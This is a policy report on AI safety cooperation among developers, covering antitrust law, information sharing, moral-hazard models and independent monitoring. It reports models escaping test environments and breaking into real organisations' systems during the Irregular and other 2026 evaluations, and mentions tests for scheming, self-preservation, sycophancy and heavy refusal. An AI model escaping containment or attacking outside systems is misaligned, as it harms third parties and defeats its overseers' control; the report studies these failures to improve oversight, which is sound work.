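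One such penalty is the loss of benefits reserved for members. Suppose membership adds 1 to each developer's yearly payoff until the year after it cheats. T rises to 6 and R to 4, while P stays at 1, so the required δ falls from 0.5 to (6−4)/(6−1), or 0.4. Suitable benefits include a vote on standards, a share of pooled computing time and early warning of new attacks.

Access to a powerful model can also be a member benefit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model they use to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* cites a ProMarket analysis which argued that this arrangement might break US competition law. Even if a consortium reserves other benefits for its members, it should give urgent warnings to any developer at risk.

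### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, along with details such as who the attackers may be and how they get in. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as developing biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

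Sharing is voluntary. The Forum wrote protocols for each category and set up a legal and technical system for exchanging material confidentially, which is meant to protect intellectual property and keep members within competition law. It has published little about how the system works day to day. A member deciding how far to rely on it would want to know whether the others must report a dangerous flaw and, if so, how quickly.

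In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

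These results show that rivals are willing to exchange sensitive material, but not how much difference the exchange makes. The Forum did not say how many reports there were or give an example of an attack that a shared warning had stopped. It could publish the number of warnings and the average time from a warning to a fix without revealing anything about a particular flaw.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-evaluation

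In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped with harmful requests, tried to preserve themselves or undermined human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put the developer's rules ahead of conflicting requests from users, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed to reach a goal.

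Both companies found weaknesses in each other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models followed the developer's rules well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3. In the test for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced errors but made the models less useful.

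The exercise had clear limits. Each company used its own tests, so the results don't amount to a ranking. The companies also compete for the same customers, and neither was an independent monitor of the other. Most importantly, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the models were already public, so a bad result could not have stopped a dangerous release. Felstead suggests that fear of competition regulators may explain why the companies tested only public models. Protecting trade secrets is at least as plausible a reason, since early access to a rival's next model would be very valuable.

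### When safety knowledge reveals capabilities

Safety information can help a rival build a more powerful product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Test results can also help rivals. If a developer warns that its new model can break into a corporate network unaided, its rivals learn that this is possible and may be able to guess which training method achieved it.

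The danger depends on what members share. Procedures for reporting incidents or checking new employees' backgrounds carry little risk. Members need to be more careful with alignment methods (ways of making a model pursue the goals its developer intends) and detailed tests of dangerous capabilities.

One precaution is a restricted team, a small group of named safety and security staff at each company who may see the shared material but may not pass it to colleagues who build or sell products. The member companies should also agree how long someone must wait before moving from the restricted team to a product team. Otherwise a company could rotate engineers through the restricted team to collect its rivals' secrets.

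Staged disclosure releases information in steps. Suppose one member discovers a jailbreak that works on everybody's models. That member first tells the others what type of request is dangerous, so they can watch for it. It then gives working examples to the restricted teams, which use them to build and test a fix. Once the fix is in place, the consortium publishes a general description for developers outside it. For tests of unreleased models, an outside laboratory can disclose even less, telling the other members only which safety thresholds a model crossed.

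Both precautions slow the response, because fewer people can work on the problem and some of them don't have all the relevant information. In an emergency, the consortium should be able to skip a stage and record who received what.

### What US competition law forbids

The first question under US competition law, or antitrust law, is whether companies have made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. A company acting alone does not break this rule, even if it pauses its own research for a year and its rivals happen to do the same. But a shared understanding can count as an agreement, even without a signed contract.

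Courts treat some agreements as illegal even if the companies can show that they had good motives or that the public gained. This rule, called *per se* illegality, normally applies when competitors fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would be fixing prices, even if they spent all the extra revenue on safety research. If one agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, they would be dividing up customers.

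Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm to competition. A joint project that produces a better test at lower cost has a good chance of passing. Safety alone is a weaker defence. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts may not assume that competition itself is harmful.

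The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which built on a 1984 law, gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture instead of condemning it outright. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who sues it successfully can recover only actual damages, not the usual three times that amount. The venture may also recover its legal fees if it wins.

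The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Its guarantee applies to companies making or performing a contract, so a consortium should not rely on informal understandings between researchers. The act excludes agreements that divide markets or restrict how members market or supply their products. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the venture does not reasonably need.

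Congress extended the act in 2004 to organisations that develop standards, but only if their procedures are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protection covers the organisation but not the participating companies. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have trouble qualifying if its three founders wrote the standards among themselves.

The federal government, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust suits, and private parties bring most of them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress.

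### Applying the law to safety work

Joint testing is among the legally safest activities for a consortium. Felstead concludes that designing and running shared tests, or exchanging technical benchmarks, would probably fall under the 1993 act. The risk is that access to an unreleased model can reveal when a rival plans to launch it and what it will be able to do. Restricted teams therefore protect members legally as well as commercially.

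Incident sharing has a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC jointly said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The following year, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which explicitly exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. A report that a model escaped its test environment, with the technical cause and the fix, resembles this threat information. The report should leave out the customers affected, the revenue lost and the new launch date unless another member needs a detail to protect itself.

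Pooling computing power for joint safety research also carries fairly low legal risk, since the 1993 act allows a venture to set up and run shared facilities. Records of who uses the machines are more sensitive, because they can reveal how large a model a rival is training. If dues depend on each member's total computing, an outside accountant should collect the figures and tell the members only what each one owes. A cap on the computing that members may use to train their own models would be much riskier, because it would restrict output.

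An agreed slowdown is the hardest case because its purpose is to make competitors produce less or produce later. Felstead compares four ways to bring about a pause, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, without an agreement | Low |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails a test | High; a court may condemn it outright |
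| Each developer signs with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Still considerable, but there is an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation orders the pause | None for complying with it |

An auditor helps the developers' case under competition law if it is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no room to favour one company. The developers could then point to industries where the product could not exist without some joint restriction, as when sports teams agree on the rules of a game. But the comparison is uncertain, because AI developers can clearly sell models without agreeing when to pause.

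OpenAI's charter includes a promise that might breach competition law if carried out. The company says that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead argues that assisting the rival would probably require the rival's consent, and that the two steps together might then count as an agreement to restrict output.

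Lawyers disagree about whether competition law would allow a well-designed slowdown. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and then at its purpose. He thinks the developers should have presented their plan as joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law permits restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

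Bergmayer's approach is the safer one for a consortium. Members can agree on how to test a model and publish the results while each decides for itself when to release. This won't stop a reckless member, but a bad published result would give customers, insurers and regulators a reason to act. A rule that no member may release a model until it passes the tests would be stronger, but it would restrict how members supply their products, so it would probably fall outside the 1993 act.

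A consortium must also avoid turning its minimum standard into a maximum. Clubic describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A safety standard should therefore state that members may exceed it. The case also shows that a US exemption would not be enough for developers that sell their models in Europe.

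### Felstead's proposals for reform

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty alone may discourage it. A company may decide that even a small chance of a long investigation outweighs the benefit of a joint test. He proposes four remedies.

The first is to amend the 1993 act to cover safety pauses too. A pause would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. This would solve the hardest legal problem, although Congress would have to decide who reviews the pause and how long it may last. A poorly defined trigger could let the companies call any commercially convenient delay a safety measure.

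The second is an exemption for sharing information about risks from frontier models, based on the existing exemption for cybersecurity. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in 2025 that would protect exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce these risks. The bill would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. It protects "assistance" so broadly that a company might claim it covers help in delaying a product.

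The third remedy doesn't need Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Felstead wants new ones that state which kinds of AI safety work are acceptable. The old guidelines had "safety zones" that covered, for example, companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. There are so few frontier developers that these zones would rarely help them. New guidelines would have to judge a project by what its members do together instead of by their size.

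Finally, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says how it would probably respond to a specific plan. This is the quickest option for a consortium that already has a draft agreement. But the companies have to describe their plan to the government, and a favourable answer does not stop a private party from suing.

The cybersecurity-style exemption offers the best balance because it would protect the exchanges that matter most in an emergency without requiring a decision on whether companies may jointly limit competition.

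### The dispute over a waiver

The debate became political on 12 September 2026, when Amodei asked for a limited antitrust waiver in his essay. The waiver would let rivals discuss jointly limiting how fast they develop AI, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Within hours, OpenAI head Sam Altman, xAI head Elon Musk and Hassabis had backed versions of the idea.

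Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver, Business Today reported. He compared their talks to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because they were largely discussing different activities. Existing law leaves room for the work Lehane described, such as common standards. The risk of outright condemnation begins with the subject Amodei wanted to discuss, which was how fast the companies develop their models. A consortium can start without a waiver if it limits itself to research, testing and warnings, but its members would need a change in the law or a government order to slow development together.

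Regulators have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden. He thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

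The Justice Department has been more open to giving guidance. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was willing to consider "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He also said the department was monitoring cooperation among AI companies. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of antitrust, said the government was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

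The two agencies are also working on new general guidelines for competitors that collaborate. They began a public inquiry in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July. Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation by early December. The Justice Department announced AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes.

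Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also wanted guidance without an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should get special protection. Several favoured business reviews. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. The Chamber did not publish a count of the answers, so they are more useful as arguments than as a poll.

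Without waiting for new guidelines, a consortium can put its research and testing into a written contract, notify both agencies under the 1993 act and request a business review of its rules for sharing information about incidents. It should leave any proposal for a joint slowdown out of that request, so that a dispute over the slowdown does not delay the testing and warnings.

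## Why shared safeguards can make members less careful

When a consortium provides common tests, filters and emergency help, many members will be tempted to spend less on their own precautions. Whether this does harm depends on why they spend less, which is rarely clear from a company's accounts.

### Free riding, moral hazard and division of labour

Moral hazard occurs when a developer cuts its own testing because it trusts the shared filter. Compulsory dues and matching payments don't prevent this, since a developer can pay in full and still test less. Free riding is a separate problem, because a developer that pays no dues but tests its own models thoroughly puts nobody in danger.

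When members of a consortium spend less on their own safety work, the cause can be moral hazard or a sensible division of labour. Suppose each of five members employs ten people to test whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon, and the consortium then sets up a joint team that does this testing better for all of them. If the members move their fifty testers to dangers that nobody is checking, the public is safer, even though every company now does less biological testing. If they dismiss the testers and release their models sooner, the public may be no safer. The fall in research spending at SEMATECH's member companies was open to the same two explanations.

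A consortium can learn more by testing members' models than by counting staff. For example, it could run the same set of attacks on each member's model every year with the shared filter switched off. If a model becomes easier to misuse over the years in these tests, the member is probably relying on the filter.

### A model of how much care a member takes

The numbers in this model are illustrative and describe no real company. Let e stand for the care a member takes, and let its chance of a serious failure in a given year be 0.2/e. Each unit of care costs $10 million a year, and a failure costs the member $800 million. A shared filter stops a fraction s of failures before they do any damage. The member's expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, is

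10e + (1−s) × (0.2/e) × 800.

The member chooses the e that makes this cost as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 10 = 160(1−s)/e², so

e = 4√(1−s).

Without a filter, s is 0 and the member chooses e = 4, which leaves a 5% risk of failure. A filter that stops 75% of failures would cut this to 1.25% if the member stayed as careful as before. But with the filter, the member chooses e = 2, so its own precautions let through twice as many failures and the risk is 2.5%. The filter still halves the risk, but the drop in care cancels a third of the reduction the filter could have achieved.

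This decision is good for the member because it saves $20 million on care and adds only $10 million to its expected losses, but the member is ignoring everyone else's losses. If each failure also cost the public $2.4 billion, the best level of care for society would be 8 without the filter and 4 with it. So even a developer that cared about the public as much as about itself would take less care once the filter was in place. Real members start with too little care and then halve it, so it matters how much of the damage they have to pay for.

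The size of the effect depends on how much care reduces risk. If the chance of failure were inversely proportional to the cube of care, starting from the same 5%, the filter would lower the risk only to about 3.5%. A member whose own precautions are very effective loses more safety when it relaxes them.

Shared safeguards can also work after a failure. An emergency team limits the damage, while a compensation fund only changes who pays. The table compares a filter that stops 75% of failures, a team that prevents 75% of the damage and a fund that pays 75% of the bill. In all three cases the member faces a quarter of its former loss at any level of care, so it chooses e = 2.

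| Shared safeguard | Chance of a damaging failure | Damage per failure | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $800 million | $40 million |
| Filter | 2.5% | $800 million | $20 million |
| Emergency team | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |
| Compensation fund | 10% | $800 million | $80 million |

The fund doubles the expected damage because it gives the member less reason to be careful and prevents nothing. The team does as well as the filter on average, but only if it can limit the damage. Some failures, such as the theft of a model's weights, are hard to undo, and for those an emergency team's effect is closer to the fund's.

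Moral hazard is mainly a danger when the consortium does a job that members would otherwise have to do themselves. A good warning service, by contrast, gives members a reason to hire staff to respond, because a warning about a new attack is useless to a developer with nobody on duty to act on it.

### When members trust a safeguard too much

In practice, members have to guess how good the filter is, and how careful they are depends on the guess. Suppose they believe that the filter stops 75% of failures when it really stops 40%. They choose e = 2, which leaves a 10% risk before the filter. The filter removes 40% of that, so the residual risk is 6%, which is higher than with no filter.

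| What members believe the filter stops | What it really stops | Care | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 4 | 5% |
| 75% | 75% | 2 | 2.5% |
| 75% | 40% | 2 | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 3.1 | 3.9% |
| 40% | 75% | 3.1 | 1.6% |

The same mediocre filter would have lowered the risk to 3.9% if members had known how few failures it stopped. If members believe the filter stops a fraction b of failures, it does harm whenever the fraction it actually stops is below 1 − √(1−b). A filter believed to stop 75% of failures does harm if it stops less than 50%, and one believed to stop 99% does harm if it stops less than 90%.

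Members may be overconfident in AI safeguards. A filter may do well against the attacks its designers knew about and badly against new ones. A long period without known failures may mean that the filter works or that nobody has tried hard to get past it. Underestimating a good filter is much safer than overestimating a bad one, as the last row of the table shows, so the consortium should tell members the lowest performance that the evidence supports and update the figure when new attacks appear.

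### Giving back safety through speed

A developer can also keep all its precautions and use the extra safety to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and decides how much of the rest to use to make its models more capable. Reaching the end early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stood to gain.

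Delay is valuable in the model because safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge makes every later AI system less dangerous. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, 0.25%. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. π is the prize's share of the developers' total possible gain, here one half. With three developers, the formula gives about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. If one rule set the pace for all three, a month of delay would have to lower the hazard by only 0.25%, because no developer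 would fall behind by waiting.

Gan then makes safety research more productive for every developer, roughly as a successful research pool would. In the starting scenario, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers kept their old pace | Computing power they then put into capability research | Risk at the new pace | Share of the gain given back |
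|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | None |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The developers speed up because, with better research, waiting another month removes less danger. In the last row they reach the model's limit, which reserves the last 5% of their computing power for safety, so they can't give up more of the gain. The gain from better research is still much larger than the part they lose by speeding up. In this model, a research pool would be worth having, though it would achieve less than its engineers expected.

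The same improvement is safer when one rule sets the developers' pace. When research is 1.25 times as productive, they again go somewhat faster, but the risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. For a similar reason, Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because its audits do not limit speed.

Gan's model assumes how fierce the competition is, so these percentages show what would follow from that assumption and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and chose κ to produce that result. Gan also fixes safety spending at 5%, so no developer in the race can cut its own testing. The 26–34% therefore measures only what is lost through speed, and moral hazard of the kind in the filter example could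 add to it. The calculation also starts from a 75% risk, far above the median estimates of 5 to 10% in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites.

The political scientist Robert Trager and several co-authors have studied the same problem as a trade-off between safety and performance. In their analysis, a developer can use a new safety method either to make its system safer or to make it more powerful at the same level of risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system's danger is its capability divided by the quality of its safeguards. A method that doubles the quality of the safeguards halves the danger if capability stays the same, but the danger doesn't change if the developer also doubles capability. A consortium that records only safety budgets would miss this, because the budget may not have changed.

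Competition makes the second choice more tempting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that races between developers amplify every other AI risk because they push companies to deploy systems before testing them properly. Shared safety research does not remove that pressure, and it may give companies a better excuse to deploy too early.

### Evidence from roads, banks and oil wells

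Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a shared safeguard. The best-known evidence on whether safeguards make people less careful comes from cars. From the mid-1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules had not lowered total road deaths. He found signs that drivers had become less careful, with fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall.

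Later research has mostly found a smaller effect. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that introduced seat belt laws at different times. They found that greater use of seat belts reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. But some equipment does seem to change behaviour. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering studied drivers in Washington State. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had given up the extra safety to make faster trips.

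James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, offered an explanation for such differences in *Risky Business* (2000). People are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have something to gain by taking more risk and if nobody controls their behaviour tightly. AI developers meet the first three conditions better than most drivers do. They know exactly which safeguards they share, and being a month faster may be worth a lot of money. They also decide as organisations, with staff who calculate costs and risks, while a driver responds mostly by habit. The modest effects of seat belt laws are therefore weak evidence that developers will stay careful. A consortium can change only the fourth condition, by controlling its members' behaviour more tightly.

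Banks are closer to AI developers in this respect. Deposit insurance promises savers their money back if a bank fails, so they have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. The insurance resembles the compensation fund in the model, although it also prevents some failures by stopping panics. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2002). Banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, especially where banks were free to set their own interest rates and institutions were weak.

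Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu later compared calm years with the financial crisis of 2007–2009 in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (2014). Before the crisis, banks took more risk in countries with generous insurance, though good supervision reduced the harm. During the crisis, banks in countries with insurance were safer. Countries that adopt deposit insurance differ from others in many ways, so neither study proves cause and effect. But they suggest that an AI consortium should expect its members' care to decline most during quiet periods, when the shared safeguard seems to have no drawbacks and members have little fear of needing it.

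The oil industry has a shared emergency service much like the one a safety consortium might build. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. No company had equipment ready that could close a well at that depth. In July ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a joint system and set up the Marine Well Containment Company to run it. The company keeps equipment ready to cap a damaged well. Other oil companies, including BP, joined later.

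In the model's terms, the Marine Well Containment Company is an emergency team. It doesn't make a blowout less likely, and it could make members more willing to drill difficult wells. Two features limit this temptation. The company that drills a well remains responsible for the damage, which cost BP more than $60 billion after Deepwater Horizon. US regulators also expect an operator to show, before it drills in deep water, that it can get containment equipment, and the operator must still follow the rules about how it builds the well.

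There appears to be no good study of whether members have drilled less carefully since 2010. One would be hard to carry out, because large blowouts are rare and the government tightened its drilling rules at about the same time. The containment company is a good example of how to organise a shared emergency service, but it isn't evidence that members stay as careful once they have one. Overall, the evidence suggests that members would quite likely undo some of a good safeguard's benefit by being less careful, but are unlikely to undo all of it.

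### One fault that reaches every member

Even if members stay careful, a single fault in a shared safeguard can expose all of them at once, which is not true of separate safeguards. Average risk figures do not show this danger.

With e = 2, each of five members has a 10% chance a year of a failure that only the filter can stop. The filter might miss one failure in four at random, or it might work perfectly in three years out of four and be completely disabled by a hidden fault in the other. Each member's residual risk is 2.5% a year in both cases, but the chance that two or more members suffer a failure in the same year is about 0.6% with the random misses and 2.0% with the hidden fault. The chance that all five do is tiny in both cases, but 256 times larger with the hidden fault.

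Several failures at once are worse than the same failures spread over many years. An emergency team large enough to help one member may have to choose among three members that need it. Customers can't switch to a safer developer if every developer has the same problem. A faulty shared test is also misleading, because five members' passes look like five pieces of evidence when they are only one.

### The Irregular incidents

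In 2026 a fault of this kind affected four of the largest AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. All four had hired Irregular, a company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* During some of its tests, models from all four developers reached the open internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

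Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem mainly to unintended internet access. The models thought they were still in a simulation. In one test, a fictional target had the same name as a real website that Irregular had overlooked. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured.

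| Developer | When it learned of the problem | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | July | 18 September |

Anthropic's cases belong with the others, since its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same supplier and the same unintended internet access. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved the fictional name that matched a real website. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different ones. The common fault is therefore better described as the unintended internet access than as the matching name, which explains only some of the break-ins.

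Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In one, OpenAI agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI by exploiting an unknown flaw, and attacked Hugging Face. In the other, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access for its tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that models from two developers went beyond the limits of those tests, and that the institute had not clearly told the models how they could use the internet. This too was a weakness in one tester's set-up that affected several developers, although Irregular was not involved.

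The Irregular case is consistent with moral hazard but doesn't prove it. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the fault and that both could have found it, for instance by checking every possible internet connection beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic may have trusted its supplier too much, or both companies may have underestimated what their models would do. To show that relying on Irregular made Anthropic less careful, we would need to know how closely Anthropic watched the tests it ran by itself.

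The fault was also hard to see. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, so a customer that looked at a small sample of the results would almost certainly have missed the problem. The earliest incidents dated from April. Irregular says the incidents usually came late in a simulation, after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools constantly raise alarms because the models are supposed to be attacking something. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests.

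Sharing a supplier seems to have had one advantage, which was that one customer's search helped to protect the others. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular warned OpenAI. Irregular's own account suggests that it was acting on Anthropic's discovery. Four separate suppliers would probably not have made the same mistake in the same months, but if they had, finding one supplier's mistake would not have revealed the others.

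The public learned much more slowly. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed its case six weeks later. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the seemingly separate breakouts at four companies were largely one problem at one supplier. A faulty test environment calls for closer checks on the supplier, rather than the better models or containment that would be needed if four developers had each lost control of a model.

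A consortium that shares a testing firm should put those checks in the contract. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a developer should be able to find out, months later, whether its tests ran on a set-up that turned out to be faulty. To make this possible, the tester must record the exact configuration of every run. The contract should also require the tester to warn all members as soon as it confirms a fault that may affect them, without waiting for each company to prepare its announcement. Members should check for themselves that a test is properly isolated before handing over a model, since they will share the consequences if it is not.

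Using several testers also helps, but only if their work overlaps. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their tasks mostly differ. For example, Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers, while Transluce examines gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If one evaluator makes a mistake, the other three may have no reason to notice. Anthropic was also discussing a review by METR in July, so METR could become the next supplier that several rivals share.

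Duplicating every test would double the cost of testing, and most tests don't need it. A consortium can reserve duplication for the few tests whose failure would do the most damage. It can have the second tester use separate equipment and scenarios, and withhold the first tester's results until both have finished.

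## How independent monitoring works

A second tester catches the first one's mistakes only if both report their findings honestly, and a tester that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient. Whether monitoring works depends on five choices: what the monitor checks, who picks and pays it, how much it may see, who reads its findings, and what happens when it finds a problem.

### How each choice can go wrong

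A monitor may check the wrong thing. Paperwork is the easiest thing to inspect, and also the easiest for a company to perfect without becoming any safer. Testing a model is better, but a good result can mislead if the developer also runs a stronger model internally that no outsider has examined.

Letting companies choose their own monitors rewards lenient monitors. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a market in which every model needs a pass from an accredited evaluator and developers choose the evaluator. A lenient evaluator's pass counts as much as a strict one's, so lenient evaluators win the customers. Because they rarely find anything, they see little reason to improve their methods.

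A monitor with too little access can do little more than repeat what the company tells it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would be safest refusing.

Findings can also reach too few people or too many. Managers can shelve a report that only they have read, but employees may stop admitting mistakes to a monitor that publishes everything. And if nobody acts on the problems a monitor finds, auditors and companies soon have little reason to produce accurate findings.

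### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how to choose and pay monitors comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant picked and paid its own auditor, though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

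Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
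- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

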